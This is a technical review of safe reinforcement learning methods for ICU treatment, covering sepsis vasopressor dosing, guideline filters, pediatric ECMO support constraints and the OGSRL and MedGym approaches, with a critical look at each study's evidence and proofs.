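Half of a dose of noradrenaline leaves the blood within seconds or minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse. A sudden increase can raise blood pressure too far or disturb the heart's rhythm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on MIMIC-III that chose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms. They counted how many of 2,160 test patients would jump between no drug and the top level, the largest possible change.

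To reduce these jumps, they added the change from the previous dose to the patient's state. They also added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\max\big(|\Delta|-0.75,\;0\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one.

| Policy | Patients with the largest jump | Time on a vasopressor | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.6% | 15% | 7.16 |
| Trained without the limit | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
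| Trained with the limit | 7.9% | 24% | 8.07 |

The changes removed most of the jumps, but the number of patients who had at least one was still three times the number under the clinicians. The changes also removed about three quarters of the estimated gain in reward. This loss may not be real, because the estimate comes from a model fitted to records in which such jumps are rare.

A policy could also avoid every violation of the limit by giving a trace of the drug first. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, just under the threshold, so it incurs no penalty and isn't counted as a violation.

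It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the improvement. Training adjusts the network in small steps, and a small step rarely changes which dose the network rates highest, so the penalty as printed gives almost no information about how to adjust the network. The code may handle this differently, or the improvement may have come from adding the dose change to the state.

### Checking every recommendation

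A system can block forbidden actions as they come up instead of relying on training to prevent them. Zhang and Mi do both. They wrote four constraints based on the 2021 international sepsis guidelines and trained a policy with a penalty for breaking them, adjusting the penalty's weight during training. A filter then checks each recommended action against the guidelines before anyone carries it out.

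They tested this in a simulation of sepsis care that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas introduced in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024). The filter reduced the violation rate from 22.88% to 0.41% and altered about 21% of decisions. The 22.88% is the rate after constrained training, and it was already the lowest of all the methods compared.

Almost all the safety in the final system therefore comes from the filter, which replaces about one in five of the trained policy's decisions. The reported survival rate of 78.4% is for the policy before filtering. A filter can lower survival if it keeps replacing an action that was part of a longer plan, so survival should be estimated separately for the filtered system.

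In a simulation, researchers can calculate the exact probability that a policy will break a limit. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does this for ICU-Sepsis, a simulation built from about 17,000 patient records. The tool, COOL-MC, maps every state the policy can reach and labels the states in clinical terms, so that a researcher can ask how likely a given event is. The results apply to patients only as far as the simulation is accurate.

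A policy that respects a limit in training can still break it with new patients. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight algorithms for this failure in simulated diabetes patients with different physiology, and studies a predictive filter that works with any of them. The risk of such failures is a good argument for filters, because they check the recommendation for the patient being treated.

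### Departing from clinicians only where the records are dense

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting rule to define support, which means having enough recorded examples of a choice to judge it. The study covered 78 children on ECMO, a heart-lung machine. Their mean age was 4.7 years, and each had an average of 80 hours of records.

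The method, Support-Constrained Fitted Q-Iteration, covers four controls: the machine's blood flow, its oxygen flow, its oxygen concentration and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. Each hour, the policy raises, lowers or leaves each control. The reward favours stable vital signs and penalises brain injury. For each control, the method works like this:

1. Sort the recorded hours into 100 groups of similar patient conditions.
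2. Count how often clinicians chose each option in each group. An option has support if the count is at least 5 (or 10 or 15, in stricter versions).
3. Estimate the future reward of each option.
4. Leave unsupported options at the frequency with which clinicians chose them. Give the combined share of the supported options to the one with the highest estimated reward.

If no option has support, the policy falls back entirely on the clinicians' frequencies.

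Suppose a group contains 40 hours, and clinicians left the oxygen flow alone in 32, raised it in 6 and lowered it in 2. With a threshold of 5, leaving and raising both have support, and together they make up 95% of the decisions. If raising has the higher estimated reward, the policy raises the flow 95% of the time, compared with 15% for the clinicians. With a threshold of 10, only leaving it alone has support, so the policy chooses each action as often as the clinicians did. Under either threshold, the policy still lowers the flow 5% of the time, even if those two cases were mistakes, because the rule never removes rare choices.

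| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 68% |
| Support threshold 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Support threshold 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Support threshold 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

With a threshold of 5, the policy disagreed with clinicians 71% less often than the unconstrained one. This shows that the rule does what its designers intended, but it is weak evidence about harm. Clinicians leave most settings unchanged in most hours, so a policy that never changed a setting would probably also agree with them most of the time.

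The estimated values cover only about the first ten hours of treatment, because the method looks ahead by repeating a one-hour calculation ten times, both when training a policy and when evaluating it. They therefore leave out a brain injury that appears on the third day, even though preventing such injuries is the method's long-term goal.

The five recorded hours that give an action support may also all come from one patient. The training data for the 100 groups come from about 52 children, two thirds of the total, so some groups may consist largely of consecutive hours from one child. If that child's doctor raised the oxygen flow five times, raising it has support for every similar child. Requiring examples from several patients would be a simple improvement, but with so few children it would leave even less room to depart from what the clinicians did. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues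 call for tests at other hospitals and direct evaluation by clinicians before any clinical use.

### Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning

A series of common actions can still put a patient in a condition that the records don't cover. If every step gives a little more fluid, each dose may be ordinary while the patient's total exceeds anything in the records. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (NeurIPS 2025) describes a method, OGSRL, that restricts the conditions a patient reaches as well as the doses.

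OGSRL learns a "guardian", a classifier that draws a tight boundary around the recorded state-action pairs. Any pair outside it has a cost of 1. The method also learns a model of how patients respond, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward in that model while limiting several costs:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g^\pi\le \bar c_g,\qquad V_{c_j}^\pi\le \bar c_j\ \text{ for each written limit } j.$$

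Here $V_g^\pi$ is the expected total cost of going outside the boundary, and $V_{c_j}^\pi$ is the expected total cost of breaking limit $j$. In the sepsis experiment, the written limits required an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

Any policy that satisfies the guardian's limit is guaranteed, with high probability, to stay inside the recorded region for a chosen number of steps. If the written limits are tightened enough to cover the model's errors, the policy is also guaranteed to satisfy the original limits and earn close to the best reward available within the region. A policy satisfies a limit on average over patients, so individual patients can still fall below it.

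The proof assumes that the response model's errors shrink smoothly as data accumulate, and that there are enough data. The printed condition on the number of records $N$ is

$$N>\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of drawing the boundary wrongly, $\alpha_c$ is the share of records that the guardian may leave outside, and $\alpha$ is a smaller share used in the proof. For $\delta=0.05$ and a gap of 0.01 between the shares, 13 records would be enough, which can't be right for a boundary in 15 dimensions. The formula looks like Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, with the square in the wrong place. The usual form requires about 15,000 records, and they would have to be independent, unlike successive records of one patient.

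The bound on the model's errors is more demanding. With 13 measurements and two drugs, it contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N h^{28}}},$$

where $h$ sets how similar two records must be for one to help predict the other. With $h=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 80 billion records. The experiment used 18,923 hospital stays with up to 18 steps each, or at most 340,000 records. A larger $h$ needs fewer records, but increases another part of the error. The theorem therefore shows that the method works with unlimited data, but probably guarantees very little for this dataset. It also covers a guardian built from polynomials, whereas the experiment used a simpler approximation.

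The experiment still shows that the guardian matters. All four learned policies below used a model of patient responses:

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian, no written limits | About 0% | Not available |
| Written limits only | About 0% | Not available |
| Guardian only | 57% | 2.32% |
| Guardian and written limits (OGSRL) | 55% | 1.38% |
| Clinicians | | 6.32% |

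Without the guardian, the policies almost never agreed with clinicians, even when they had to respect the written limits. A policy can satisfy a limit on oxygen saturation in the model by finding treatments whose effects the model predicts incorrectly.

The estimated 78% fall in mortality is hard to believe. OGSRL changes only fluids and vasopressors, and the CLASSIC and CLOVERS trials found similar mortality when they compared quite different ways of using them. The reward also gives much more weight to improvements in patients who are less ill. It is 1 divided by the SOFA score for organ failure, so an improvement from 2 to 1 adds 0.5, while one from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.008. The reported 51% increase in reward could therefore come mostly from patients who were never very ill.

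### When common practice is harmful

Support constraints rest on a weaker form of the safety assumption. They treat whatever clinicians do often as acceptable, but don't require every recorded action to be safe. The OGSRL paper comes close to stating this when it says that clinicians' individual decisions are often safe even if their long-term strategies are not the best.

A shared habit can break this assumption, but it does less damage here than in constraint inference. In the sepsis audit by Festor and colleagues, clinicians left very low arterial pressure untreated 54% of the time. In most such states, both treating and not treating would have support in the data, so the agent may choose treatment if the rewards reflect its benefit. The habit causes harm if confounding by severity hides that benefit, or if too few clinicians depart from the habit for the alternative to have support. In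 the second case, the agent has to follow the habit, much as CoCoRL forbids whatever no demonstrator did.

A fixed count also becomes more permissive as the records grow. A dangerous choice that clinicians make 2.5% of the time, like the high vasopressor doses at high blood pressure in the audit, would appear about once in 40 similar decisions but about five times in 200. Five appearances are enough to count as support under the loosest ECMO rule, and then only the estimated reward keeps the agent from choosing it every time. Requiring a minimum share of decisions instead would avoid this, but it would also exclude good treatments that few clinicians use, however many records there were.

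OGSRL adds written limits partly because some recorded treatments may be unsafe, but these limits cover only the harms that somebody thought to write down. If a common dose damages the heart without reducing oxygen saturation or urine output, it passes both the written limits and the check that treatment stays close to common practice.

### When patients tolerate different amounts

Written limits do not depend on clinicians' behaviour, but they set the same threshold for patients with different needs. For example, doctors often accept an oxygen saturation below 92% in patients with chronic lung disease. A patient whose kidneys have failed may produce almost no urine under any treatment, and a policy that aims for 0.5 mL/kg may keep giving more fluid. Festor and colleagues warn about this response to low urine output.

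Fang and colleagues use such differences to argue for learned constraints, although the hand-written cost function they tested was unusually poor and nearly eliminated vasopressors. A better rule can depend on the patient. Jia and colleagues' limit on dose changes partly does this, because it permits a high dose in someone who is already receiving one. But it would also slow a necessary increase when a patient's blood pressure collapses.

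It also matters whether a limit applies to an action or to the patient's condition, because a filter can block a dose but not a low oxygen saturation. A patient who arrives with a saturation of 85% violates the limit before the agent acts, so a limit on the total cost has to allow for violations that no treatment could prevent. If the allowance is the same for every patient, a policy can use it up on patients whose violations were avoidable.

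Someone also has to decide what an action filter should do when every option breaks a rule. Some guideline recommendations, such as the one on initial fluids in sepsis, are weak, and a filter that enforced them would turn them into absolute prohibitions. For these rules, alerting a doctor would be safer than replacing the action automatically.

### Testing policies on simulated patients

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test some of this without involving patients. It builds a separate simulator for each patient from that patient's records, combining simplified equations of physiology with a neural network that corrects them. The sepsis version uses MIMIC-III, with six measurements and three continuously adjustable treatments. It scores treatment mainly by organ function and tracks lactate separately as a measure of safety.

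The simulators can predict a patient's condition after any length of time, so researchers don't have to force irregular treatment into equal blocks, which Frost and colleagues found so damaging. Researchers can also check safety between measurements, so that a policy doesn't look safe merely because lactate has fallen again by the next blood test.

MedGym compares one policy for everyone with policies for groups of similar patients and for individuals. It tests the shared and group policies on simulated patients held out from training. Wang and colleagues report that the timing of treatment and the degree of personalisation both materially affect the results, which supports the objection to uniform limits. However, an individual policy needs a simulator built from the patient's own records, which don't exist when the patient arrives. Recognising early which kind of patient someone is remains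 an open problem.

The simulators are also least reliable in the cases that matter most for a safety test. Each one learns from a single patient's history, so if that patient never received a high dose, the simulator predicts the response to a high dose from the simplified equations and the network's extrapolation. If the patient received more drug while getting worse, the simulator may learn that the drug caused the decline.

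Even so, MedGym could support an experiment that hospital records do not allow. Researchers can generate artificial records with any policy, so they could program the simulated clinicians to share a harmful habit, train a support-constrained policy on the records, and measure how often it keeps the habit. The simulated patients would not need to match real ones exactly, because the researchers would know which treatment was better within the simulation.
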